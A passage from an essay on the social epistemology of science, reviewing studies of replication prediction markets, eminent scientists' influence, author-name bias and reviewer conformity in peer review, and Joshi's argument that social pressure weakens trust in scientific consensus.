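Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, asked psychologists to bet on whether 44 findings from three leading journals would replicate when other teams tested them again. Each participant received $100 to trade with. A contract paid $1 if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 30 cents meant that traders collectively gave the finding about a 30% chance. Traders did not have to defend their bets to the original researchers, and they made money by being right. Before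 trading, they stated their own probability that each finding would replicate in a survey.

Of the 41 replications that were finished in time, 16 succeeded, so a reader who trusted every finding would have been right 39% of the time. Market prices correctly predicted 29 of the 41 outcomes, or 71%, counting any price above 50 cents as a prediction of success. The average of the survey answers was right 58% of the time, and giving more weight to people who claimed expertise in the topic lowered this to 50%.

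It is easy to predict replications better than a reader who believes every finding. A cynic who predicted that every replication would fail would have been right about 25 of the 41, only four fewer than the market. Findings with higher prices replicated more often, which is better evidence that traders could tell stronger findings from weaker ones.

The economist Colin Camerer and his colleagues reported a more impressive result in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), which covered 21 experiments. Thirteen of the findings replicated, so someone who predicted that every finding would replicate would have been right 62% of the time. The market was right about 18 of the 21, or 86%. The survey was equally accurate, which suggests that private opinions were informative even without trading.

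*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two projects with two others, covering 103 findings. Markets correctly predicted 73% of the results and surveys 66%. Only 49% of the findings replicated, but the average market price implied a 63% chance of replication, and the average survey answer was 61%. Researchers were more sceptical than the journals but still too trusting. Some of their optimism may have been justified, since a replication can miss a real effect.

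Dreber and colleagues used the prices to estimate how likely traders thought each hypothesis was to be true before anyone had tested it. The median was about 9%. Suppose researchers test 100 such hypotheses, of which 9 are true, with studies that detect a real effect 80% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. They will get about seven correct positive results and about five false ones. If journals publish only the positive results, about five of the twelve papers will be wrong, even if every author reports her data honestly. Dreber and colleagues similarly estimated that about 43% of the significant findings were false.

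The markets therefore give only limited support to the idea that scientists' reports are more distorted than their beliefs. The traders were judging other researchers' findings, which those researchers may have sincerely believed. Dreber and colleagues recruited volunteer traders through the mailing lists of organisations that promote open science and replication, and such people are probably readier than most to doubt a published result. The traders may also have needed only public information, since weaker statistical evidence in the original paper helps to predict failure to replicate.

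More recent results suggest the problem extends well beyond those journals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 published claims replicated, or 55%. The project behind it, SCORE, also tested how well people could predict the results, and PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) calls human experts "reasonably accurate". If many researchers already doubt a finding, an outsider who counts its citations will overestimate how much they trust it.

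The test proposed for Ana's data would also work for replications, because the right answers eventually become known. If people judged the same findings more generously and less accurately in signed statements to the original authors than in anonymous ones, politeness or fear would be distorting what they say. If the two sets of answers matched, the doubts would be missing from the journals for another reason, such as that journals rarely ask for them.

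## Do eminent scientists and prevailing opinion sway which ideas are accepted?

If researchers keep their doubts to themselves, an idea may stay accepted for as long as its leading defenders are alive. The physicist Max Planck thought this often delays new theories. He wrote that a new truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it. Historians of science call this Planck's principle.

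If Planck was right, older scientists should be slower than younger ones to accept a new theory. In 1978 Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested this on Darwin's theory of evolution. According to Hektoen International, they studied the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, to 1869, and found that age had no influence on whether the scientists accepted the theory. Other accounts say that age mattered slightly. In a later study of plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move, older geologists accepted it sooner than younger ones.

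These results count against Planck's principle, but they don't rule out that reputation played a part. A scientist who privately accepted evolution but was afraid to say so may have written nothing and so be missing from the data. Age is also a poor measure of reputational pressure, because an old scientist has a published record to defend and a young one has a career to make.

### When a leading scientist dies early

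*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) suggests that eminent people may have more influence over ordinary research than over scientific revolutions. Scientists can't ignore a theory as important as Darwin's for long. But when many reasonable approaches compete and none is obviously right, one famous person may affect which ones others try.

To test this, Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They took the papers each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used PubMed, an index of medical research, to find other articles on the same topic as each paper. They treated each group of articles as a subfield, then compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were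 still alive.

After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Scientists who had never written a paper with the star published 8.6% more. They normally wrote just over three articles a year in each subfield, so the increase was about one extra article every three or four years. The increase grew over time and after five years fully offset the co-authors' decline.

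Many of the extra articles were influential. The number of articles by non-collaborators among the most-cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield wrote most of the extra articles. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and much of the growth came from articles that didn't cite the star. Azoulay and colleagues stress that this work did not necessarily contradict what the subfield already believed, so the stars need not have been protecting false theories.

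Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging an eminent scientist was enough to put outsiders off. Entry by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, but by only about 4% after the death of one with fewer. They doubt that the stars had been keeping outsiders out by rejecting their papers and grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that assess grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only another three edited journals.

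Some obstruction remains possible. A scientist who neither edits a journal nor sits on a panel can still reject a rival's paper as a referee, and the data don't include refereeing. The stars' collaborators may also have kept outsiders out of some subfields. Among the more cited stars, entry rose by about 14% where few or none of their collaborators had served on NIH panels, and did not clearly rise where more had. Azoulay and colleagues warn that such comparisons show only correlations, and several of their other comparisons could be due to chance.

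Money may also explain part of the result. The average star had received more than $16 million in NIH grants, and a star's death leaves future grants for others. Entry into the field rose by about 18% after the deaths of better-funded stars and by about 1% after the deaths of other stars. But the better-funded stars were presumably also more intimidating, so the difference may not be due to money alone.

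Outsiders may stay away from a star's subfield because they expect less credit where a stronger competitor is already at work, like the geologists choosing between crystals and mud, rather than because they fear looking unreasonable. This kind of reputation-seeking probably best explains the result, though some outsiders may have trusted the star to know which approaches were worth trying. Avoiding the subfield isn't necessarily harmful, because the newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new articles replaced work they would have done in other subfields.

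Disapproval can also drive a researcher away from a topic. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, quote a 2006 interview with the economist David Card, whose research had suggested that raising the minimum wage has little effect on employment. He later left the subject, partly because the work had "cost me a lot of friends", some of whom thought he had betrayed economics. Unlike Ana in the version of her story where she drops the question, Card had already published his surprising result, but he still chose not to collect more evidence.

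### One manuscript, two names

A famous author may also get a more favourable hearing for the same work. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. The effect violates his norm of universalism.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's prominence sways reviewers, using a real finance paper by two economists at the same university. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

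People who agree to review a paper after seeing the author's name may differ from those who agree without seeing it. For the main comparison, Huber and colleagues therefore used 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations did not name an author and who saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript. The table shows the percentage of reviewers who made each recommendation.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
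|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| None | 48.2 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Smith | 22.5 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 20.6 |

Every reviewer read the same paper, but the difference could still be partly rational, because an author's record is evidence about her work. Suppose that half of all submissions deserve publication and that a reviewer who reads a paper reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. If she thinks an anonymous paper is bad, it still has a 30% chance of deserving publication. Now suppose that 90% of papers by Nobel laureates deserve it. If she knows that the author is a laureate, the same bad impression leaves a chance of

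(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79.

A reviewer should then recommend a paper she would have rejected without the author's name. If only 30% of papers by unknown authors deserve publication, a good impression of one would raise the chance that it does to only 50%.

Editors usually know who wrote a paper and ask reviewers to judge its contents. If the editor and two reviewers each take the author's record into account, it counts three times. Each person has reasoned sensibly, but the editor learns less about the paper from the reviews than she thinks.

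Some of the reviewers' other answers are harder to justify in this way. Smith's name improved the ratings on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can judge figures for themselves, even though they may have to trust an author about how he handled his data. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of a person in one respect raises their ratings in others.

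They think it unlikely that reviewers were trying to please Smith, since he would never learn who had reviewed the paper. But the editor who invited them would know. Rejecting a Nobel laureate's paper may seem risky to a reviewer who wants that editor to think her competent, and the experiment can't separate this worry from sincere admiration. Still, trust in Smith's ability, partly rational and partly excessive, more likely explains most of the effect, because it also explains the ratings of minor details.

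The experiment used one paper, one journal and two people, whose names may have suggested differences in nationality or ethnicity as well as fame. Reviewers also knew that their reports would form part of a study, though not what it was about. Being little known hurt Inoua less when the invitation named him than when reviewers first saw his name on the paper. Those who had agreed to review a paper by him made recommendations that did not differ significantly from those for an anonymous paper, though Smith still had an advantage.

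Evidence from computer science points in a similar direction. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 conferences, some of which hid authors' names from reviewers. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of the articles at conferences that showed names, even after adjustments for the conference's size, age and reputation. But the conferences chose their own rules, so those that showed names may have differed in other ways.

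Reviewers can favor famous authors without favoring accepted ideas. *Is novel research worth doing?* examines peer review at 49 journals and reports no strong association between reviewers' recommendations and how novel a paper was. But a paper can be novel without contradicting anyone, so this doesn't show how reviewers would treat Ana's ash layer.

### Scores from reviewers who didn't exist

Reviewers can also influence one another. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools, most of them from Harvard, to judge 47 short research proposals in a real competition. The reviewers worked online and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores, such as 2 to 5, supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these scores, which were always all higher or all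 lower than the reviewer's own. Everyone could then change their score.

Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own in 47% of reviews, nearly always towards the invented ones and usually by one point. Reviewers in a control group could also revise their scores but saw no others, and none of their 30 reviews changed. Only the initial scores counted towards the awards.

The reviewers did not know who the others were, and only the competition's staff could see whether anyone had changed a score, so reviewers had little to gain in reputation by agreeing. Trust in other experts better explains why some changed their scores, but if that was the reason, they should have changed them more. If a reviewer gives a proposal 7 and learns that two equally capable colleagues gave it 3 and 4, the average of the three scores is less than 5, so she should lower hers by more than two points. The average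 change in the experiment was only about half a point, including reviewers who kept their original scores. In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy says that it is generally good to consider other experts' opinions, but he worries that some groups do it more than others.

The most cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than the rest, and women changed theirs about 13% more often than men, particularly in subfields with few women. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured the quality of a review by how close its score was to the average of the other reviewers' real scores. By this measure, women reviewed as well as men, and highly cited reviewers did about as well as others. If the reviewers had met as a committee, eminent men's opinions might have counted for more simply because those men were less willing to change them.

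Reviewers were also much less willing to raise a very low score than to lower a very high one. They changed 24% of very low scores and 64% of very high ones. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers may find it more embarrassing to have been too generous than too strict. If so, the wish to look rigorous affected them even when almost nobody could see their answers. But a reviewer may also have good reason to stand by a very low score if she has found a fatal flaw that she thinks the others missed, while a reviewer who gives a high score may only have failed to find one. Whatever the reason, this puts risky proposals at a disadvantage, because they are more likely than safe ones to attract at least one very low score.

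The experiment had no independent measure of which proposals were best, so it can't show whether the changes made the scores more accurate. It also can't show what happens when people meet in person, where Asch's results suggest the pressure to agree would be stronger.

### Hayek or Freud?

Javdani and Chang wanted to know whether economists judge an argument by who made it. In 2017 and 2018 they asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. Some participants saw a mainstream name with a statement. Others saw the name of someone further from the mainstream, so the same statement could be credited to the economist Friedrich Hayek or to Sigmund Freud. A third group saw no names.

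Participants who saw a mainstream name rated their agreement at 3.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Showing a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.26 points (0.22 standard deviations), and removing the name lowered it by 0.41 points (0.35 standard deviations). Yet 82% of participants said people should reject an argument only because of its substance.

Javdani and Chang interpret the larger effect as authority bias, which means giving a statement too much credit because an important person made it. But the participants who saw no names also read a message explaining that the researchers had left out the sources so that people would judge the statements by their content alone. This message may have encouraged them to read more critically, so the missing names may not have caused the whole difference.

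Javdani and Chang's main evidence for ideological bias is that the effect of naming a less mainstream source, often one on the left, depended on the participant's own politics. The table shows how much each change lowered agreement, in standard deviations.

| Participant's politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Centre | 0.28 | 0.40 |
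| Right | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Far right | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Javdani and Chang argue that if mainstream sources were simply more reliable, economists of every political view should have responded to them equally. Economists on the right were also the most likely to say that only content should matter.

The Bayesian objection applies here too. An economist who believes that left-wing writers are usually wrong about markets has a reason to trust them less, even if that belief is mistaken. Many of the statements were also ambiguous, and the name may have affected how readers interpreted them. A call for fairer markets could mean something more radical coming from a Marxist than from Hayek.

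In a 2019 version of the paper, Javdani and Chang report that changing or removing the names had similar effects on experts in the relevant area and on non-experts. This is stronger evidence against rational trust, because someone who knows a subject well should have less need of an author's name to judge a claim about it. Ideology therefore seems to explain much of the difference between the two kinds of names, and excessive respect for authority may explain part of the effect of removing them. Reputation-seeking is a weaker explanation, because participants had little reason to think that their answers in an online survey would affect their standing. Perhaps only about 15% of the economists invited took part, and those who did may not be typical.

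### Immigration and the people who study it

Ideology might affect months of research as well as quick survey answers. Javdani and Chang cite work by Jelveh and colleagues, who inferred American economists' politics partly from their campaign donations and the petitions they signed. The economists' politics correlated with the size of the effects they reported in policy-relevant research. But this could be because economists with different politics study different questions or use different data.

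Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined an experiment that avoids this problem. In it, 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. An earlier version of the paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that the teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse.

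Borjas and Breznau trace the difference to research design choices, such as which years and countries to include and what else to adjust for. An analyst who tries several defensible combinations and stops when the answer looks right is doing what Birge thought physicists did with the speed of light. Other participants also judged the teams' methods, and gave lower marks to those of teams with strong views in either direction.

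In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced these numbers but found that the association depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had coded their variables in a way that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Auspurg and Brüderl conclude that the association isn't robust.

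Four teams out of 71 could matter this much because so few participants opposed immigration. Borjas and Breznau write in City Journal that fewer than one in ten wanted stricter immigration laws, or at most 15 of the 158, while half wanted the laws relaxed. Any estimate of how opponents of immigration do research therefore rests on a handful of teams, so a few contrary results can change it substantially.

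Even if the association were secure, it would not prove that ideology was the cause. A researcher who has read convincing evidence that immigration doesn't weaken the welfare state may favour immigration for that reason and choose her methods in light of the same evidence. The experiment also didn't vary who would judge the teams, so it can't show whether anyone was trying to please colleagues. Ideology remains a plausible explanation of the original result, but the criticism leaves little firm evidence of an effect.

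## How far should a consensus formed under social pressure be trusted?

Most people who want to know when a volcano last erupted will find out what geologists agree on and believe that, rather than reading the research. If geologists have reasons to keep contrary results to themselves, an outsider has to decide how much to trust that agreement.

Joshi, in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, argues that it counts for less than it seems to. His argument has four steps:

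1. If people have a strong enough incentive not to share evidence against a claim, many of them won't share it.
2. The evidence that does circulate is then likely to be one-sided.
3. This makes it more likely that somebody has, or could find, evidence that would weaken or overturn the claim.
4. Anyone who learns of the incentive therefore has a reason to be less confident, even if she can find no fault with the evidence in front of her.

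In philosophy, a defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Joshi thinks social pressure is at least a partial defeater, so a person who notices it should lower her confidence but need not give up the belief. Other things she knows may cancel the defeater.

### Three engineers and a dam

Joshi imagines three engineers who look after a dam. Local politicians are proud of it, and nobody wants to hear it criticised. All three engineers know that the builders used proper materials and the structural engineering is good. One also knows that rainfall has been unusually high, the second that the spillway has design defects, and the third that maintenance of the outlet pipe has been poor. Each keeps her worry to herself. If all five facts carry equal weight, each engineer has two reasons to think the dam will hold and one to think it will break, but together they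 have three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold.

Suppose the odds start even, and each fact either doubles or halves the odds that the dam will hold. Each engineer's own evidence then gives odds of 2 to 1 that it will hold, or a 67% chance. All five facts together give odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. None of the engineers has reasoned badly, so teaching them to be less biased wouldn't help.

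What the engineer who knows about the rainfall should believe depends on how she interprets her colleagues' silence. Suppose they have inspected the spillway and the pipe, and that each inspection finds a fault two times in three if the dam is going to break and one time in three if it isn't. If her colleagues were free to speak, their silence would mean that they had found nothing wrong. Each clean inspection would double the odds that the dam will hold, raising them from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, and she could be 89% confident in it. If they never discuss inspections, she learns nothing from their silence and should remain 67% confident.

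Joshi thinks she should be less confident than her own evidence would warrant, and his example supports him because the pressure applies only to bad news. If her colleagues would gladly have announced that the spillway and the pipe were sound, their silence suggests that they found faults. If she is certain they would have announced it, her confidence should fall to 33%, the same as if they had told her about the faults.

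Groups can overlook evidence even without social pressure, though pressure makes the problem worse. Joshi cites psychological research showing that people in a discussion tend to focus on what most of them already know and neglect facts that only one person knows.

### Marbles that sink

Joshi's other example is a jar of 100 marbles, some red and some blue. Someone shakes the jar, takes ten marbles from the top, and gets eight blue and two red. The sample seems representative, so she can be fairly confident that most of the marbles in the jar are blue. Then she learns that the red marbles are heavier and tend to sink when the jar is shaken.

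To put numbers on this, suppose the jar contains either 60 blue marbles and 40 red ones or the reverse, with equal probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that she draws one marble at a time, puts it back and shakes the jar again. If the marbles all weigh the same, her sample is

(0.6 / 0.4)⁸ × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 11.4

times as likely to come from the mostly blue jar, which makes that jar 92% probable. The table shows how the answer changes if each red marble is less likely than each blue one to reach the top.

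| Chance of a red marble reaching the top | Probability that most marbles are blue |
|---|---|
| Same as a blue one | 92% |
| A quarter of a blue one's | 51% |
| A tenth of a blue one's | 30% |
| Either the same or a quarter, with equal probability | 59% |

If the chance is a quarter, samples from both jars are usually mostly blue, averaging 8.6 blue marbles out of ten from one jar and 7.3 from the other, so a sample with eight blue marbles is almost no help in telling the jars apart. If the chance is a tenth, the two red marbles in that sample are more than either jar would usually produce, which suggests that there are many red ones underneath. The last row shows that she should be a good deal less confident even if she only suspects that the red marbles are heavier.

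Joshi compares contrary evidence to red marbles that sink, so that a sample taken from the top contains too few of them. If eight out of ten published papers support the accepted view, researchers may have obtained just as many results against it but left them unpublished. Joshi adds that a second force could cancel the first, for example if the red marbles contained iron and a magnet pulled them upwards. But the person drawing the marbles would need to know how strong the magnet was. He acknowledges that evidence is often more complicated than marbles.

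### Mill's argument

Joshi presents his argument as a reconstruction of part of *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill wrote that people can be sure of an opinion only if there is "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving" it, and he applied this even to Newton's physics. He worried less about laws than about stigma, particularly when people could lose their livelihoods because of it.

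Joshi argues that the freedom to question a theory matters even when the evidence for it is excellent, as it was for Newton's theory in 1859. Social pressure can keep evidence from physicists in two ways. Someone with a small piece of contrary evidence has little reason to risk her reputation by sharing it if it wouldn't change the overall picture. Pressure also discourages people from looking for evidence that nobody has found yet. Newton's theory did turn out to be wrong in some conditions, and a strong enough stigma might have deterred Einstein from challenging it.

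Mill thought that people could know the truth even when no one disagreed. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote him asking whether some people must persist in error so that others can know the truth, and replying that he believes "no such thing". Levy (2026) notes in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* that Mill thought continual debate was necessary in morals, religion and politics, but that experts could establish scientific claims from the evidence. On this reading, a unanimous field can deserve full confidence, as long as its members could have disagreed safely.

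### When pressure keeps out bad evidence

Evidence can be misleading, and people often weigh it badly. Pressure not to spread a worthless argument might therefore make everyone's beliefs more accurate.

Joshi replies with another example. Benazir has evidence that she thinks supports a claim. Carol is sure the claim is false and can punish her for sharing the evidence with Arturo, who has no opinion. People examine an argument more strictly when they dislike its conclusion, so Arturo is probably a fairer judge of Benazir's evidence than Carol is. Even if Carol is perfectly rational, she doesn't know everything Arturo knows, and Benazir's evidence might justify the claim when combined with his. In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi argues that a censor needs a stronger justification for her view than knowledge requires.

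In his reply, Joshi assumes that people are better at judging the evidence in front of them than at predicting when staying silent will do good in the long run. He also assumes that social pressure doesn't reliably favour the truth. To support the second assumption, he cites Mill's examples of persecuted truths and the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of a "spiral of silence", in which people who think their opinion is losing ground stop expressing it, making it look even less popular and silencing others. The winning opinion may simply have had the loudest and best-organised supporters.

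Mill's historical examples may be a biased sample. People remember persecuted truths because they were eventually accepted, and have little reason to remember the nonsense that ridicule stopped from spreading. Scientists' scorn also often depends on how good the evidence is. Joshi accepts this, and limits his argument to pressure that doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence. There is reason to distrust a field if scientists punish the author of a careful study for its unpopular conclusion, but not if a journal rejects a study for sloppy statistics. He admits that the two kinds of pressure can be hard to tell apart.

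### Warnings from experts

Joshi also accepts that experts may sometimes be right to tell people to disregard evidence. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, describes how a speaker can make a claim while warning listeners that they will hear apparent evidence against it that is misleading or that the speaker has already taken into account. For example, a doctor might warn patients about a small study linking a vaccine to autism, because larger analyses have found no link. Climate scientists might say that their models already include changes in the sun's activity. But people can also use such warnings to protect false beliefs from correction, which Begby calls "epistemic grooming".

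Begby argues that if a listener has good reason to trust a speaker's claim, she normally has good reason to trust the speaker's judgement of all the evidence for it, including a warning that others will disagree. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning carries no weight by itself. If a stranger says that it is two o'clock but other people will say it is four, a listener should trust the stranger less. A law professor's warning about arguments over an abortion ruling carries more weight, but only because the listener already has reason to think the professor knows the subject. It would not justify ignoring an equally expert professor who disagreed.

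The value of a warning therefore depends on how good the expert's own evidence is. Joshi argues that experts can be trusted in this way only if pressure has not filtered what they know. The three engineers were experts, but none could have reliably assured anyone that the dam was safe. He also imagines a dictatorship called Utopia, where economists who report bad news disappear. The remaining economists may publish accurate graphs, but a citizen shouldn't put much trust in their conclusion that the economy is thriving. She can trust Utopia's meteorologists much more, because the regime doesn't care what they find.

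Sometimes no single group of experts has all the relevant evidence. Engineers judging the quality of a city's water, for instance, may need to hear from residents who see what comes out of their taps.

### Could any consensus be dismissed this way?

Almost every field penalises some opinions, so a creationist could use Joshi's argument to dismiss biology. In *Is There a Duty to Speak Your Mind?*, Hannon points out that the argument would also cast doubt on research into gun control, carbon taxes, the economic effects of illegal immigration and many other subjects. These are often the subjects on which governments most need reliable answers.

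A suspicion of pressure is rarely strong enough to justify ignoring a consensus. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability, and that specialists free of pressure would agree on it 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Their agreement makes it 95% probable. If there is a 10% chance that pressure would have made them agree whatever the evidence, the claim is still 87% probable, and if there is a 50% chance, it is 65% probable. Even if pressure would certainly have produced agreement, the probability stays at 50%, so an outsider would need other evidence to think the claim probably false.

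Hannon also suggests that opposite pressures may cancel out. If one community discourages arguments for a view and another discourages arguments against it, each will have a one-sided picture, but society as a whole may not. This helps only if somebody considers the arguments from both communities, and facts that both prefer to ignore will still be missing.

In 2025, Joshi made the stronger argument that experts must answer even poor objections, since laypeople can't tell which ones are poor. Levy replies that laypeople can't tell which answers are good either, so watching experts respond wouldn't help them. He thinks laypeople can instead reason that a good objection would have been dealt with by now. This reasoning is justified if experts address serious objections and change their minds when an objection is good enough, and if the public would hear about the change.

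Levy gives the example of the Santorini eruption, which researchers have dated to between 1627 and 1600 BCE. If he saw a video that put it around 2500 BCE, he couldn't dismiss the video on the grounds that he would have heard if expert opinion had changed, because newspapers might not report a change on such an obscure subject. For the same reason, people who hear about Ana's ash layer can't assume that they would have heard if geologists had changed their minds about it.

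Levy acknowledges that this kind of trust is justified only when the experts are reliable. Wrongly dismissing a good objection may feel the same as rightly dismissing a bad one. His reply therefore deals well with cranks whom scientists ignore, but less well with the dam, where the experts never told one another what they knew. He thinks keeping some objections off social media could be harmless if experts had already considered them. Pressure on the experts themselves is more serious, because it can stop them from considering an objection at all.

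### Judging experts by their manner

Outsiders usually can't observe this pressure. Joshi, in *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, warns that they may take a community's conclusions at face value because they don't know what its members are afraid to say. Outsiders might try to judge the experts by their behaviour instead, and the philosopher David Matheson suggested looking for people who take opposing views seriously and admit their mistakes.

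Harris, in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, argues that non-experts often pass this test more easily than real experts do, and that public debates are no better a test. A flat-earther can prepare replies to the few well-known reasons for thinking the earth is round, but a scientist can't prepare for every bad argument an opponent might invent. Conspiracy theorists can also seem better at explaining the evidence, because they connect unrelated facts and emphasize small puzzles, such as the apparent fluttering of the American flag on the moon. They urge people to think for themselves, yet research Harris cites found that they use other people's advice much as everyone else does.

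Harris doubts that experts could solve the problem by behaving more like their rivals. A scientist who refused to rely on colleagues' results would spend her career repeating their work. One who gave discredited ideas an equal hearing would waste time and might come to believe some of them. He suggests that laypeople rely more on scientific institutions than on the apparent character of individual scientists, and learn to distrust showy open-mindedness the way they distrust a used car salesman's friendliness.

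But institutions can suffer from the pressures Joshi describes, and an expert's manner won't show whether they do. A geologist who refuses to discuss a late date for an eruption could sound equally impatient whether she is tired of a bad argument or defending an earlier date that her colleagues are afraid to question.

Listeners also react differently to the same behaviour depending on who is speaking. Saint-Croix imagines Reina, the only woman in a programming class, who notices a mistake in the professor's algorithm. She is afraid the others won't take her seriously, so she lowers her voice and uses technical jargon. If they notice she is trying to sound competent, they may trust her even less, and those who already doubt women's ability may be watching for signs of that effort. If she says nothing, the mistake may go uncorrected.

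Saint-Croix cites research on hiring in which employers gave lower ratings to candidates they caught trying to make a good impression. Employers were also more likely to notice honest attempts than deceptive ones, so they may have suspected the wrong candidates. In another study she cites, people found a paranormal story more believable if the storyteller claimed to be a former sceptic, unless they had been made suspicious of the storyteller's motives.

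Reina's case also shows that a group can lose evidence even if no conclusion is taboo. Nobody in her class objects to corrections in general, but a person who expects not to be believed may never offer one. An outsider who wants to know whether a field's evidence is representative therefore has to ask which people can speak without too much risk to themselves, as well as what they are allowed to say.

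### When to discount more, and when less

The best sign of harmful pressure is that scientists treat equally careful studies differently depending on their conclusions. An outsider should discount the consensus heavily if careless work that supports the accepted view gets published easily while careful work against it damages its author's career. But the discount should be small if careless work meets the same criticism whichever side it supports, even if dissenters complain of hostility.

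Joshi suggests, as a rough guide, that harmful pressure is more likely where researchers care emotionally about the answer, as they often do when it bears on politics, morality or religion. Few people have strong feelings about which of two materials conducts electricity better. But this guide would miss cases like the pre-war measurements of the speed of light, in which nobody had a moral stake, so a famous accepted value can also be a warning sign of such pressure.

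How far to trust a consensus also depends on what it is based on. In *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to “Disciplinary Competence”*, Sokal (2026) argues that whether a once-controversial question is settled should depend mainly on epistemic criteria and only secondarily on sociological ones. An outsider who can't judge the evidence can still ask how many independent sources it came from.

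A consensus deserves more trust if events would soon expose a mistake, if rival groups with different loyalties accept it, or if the field has changed its mind before when the evidence changed. Published dissent can also be reassuring. If geologists regularly publish dates that most of their colleagues think are wrong, and keep their jobs, then the absence of evidence against an accepted date is some evidence that the date is right. If they never publish such dates, an outsider can't tell whether anyone has looked for evidence against the accepted one.
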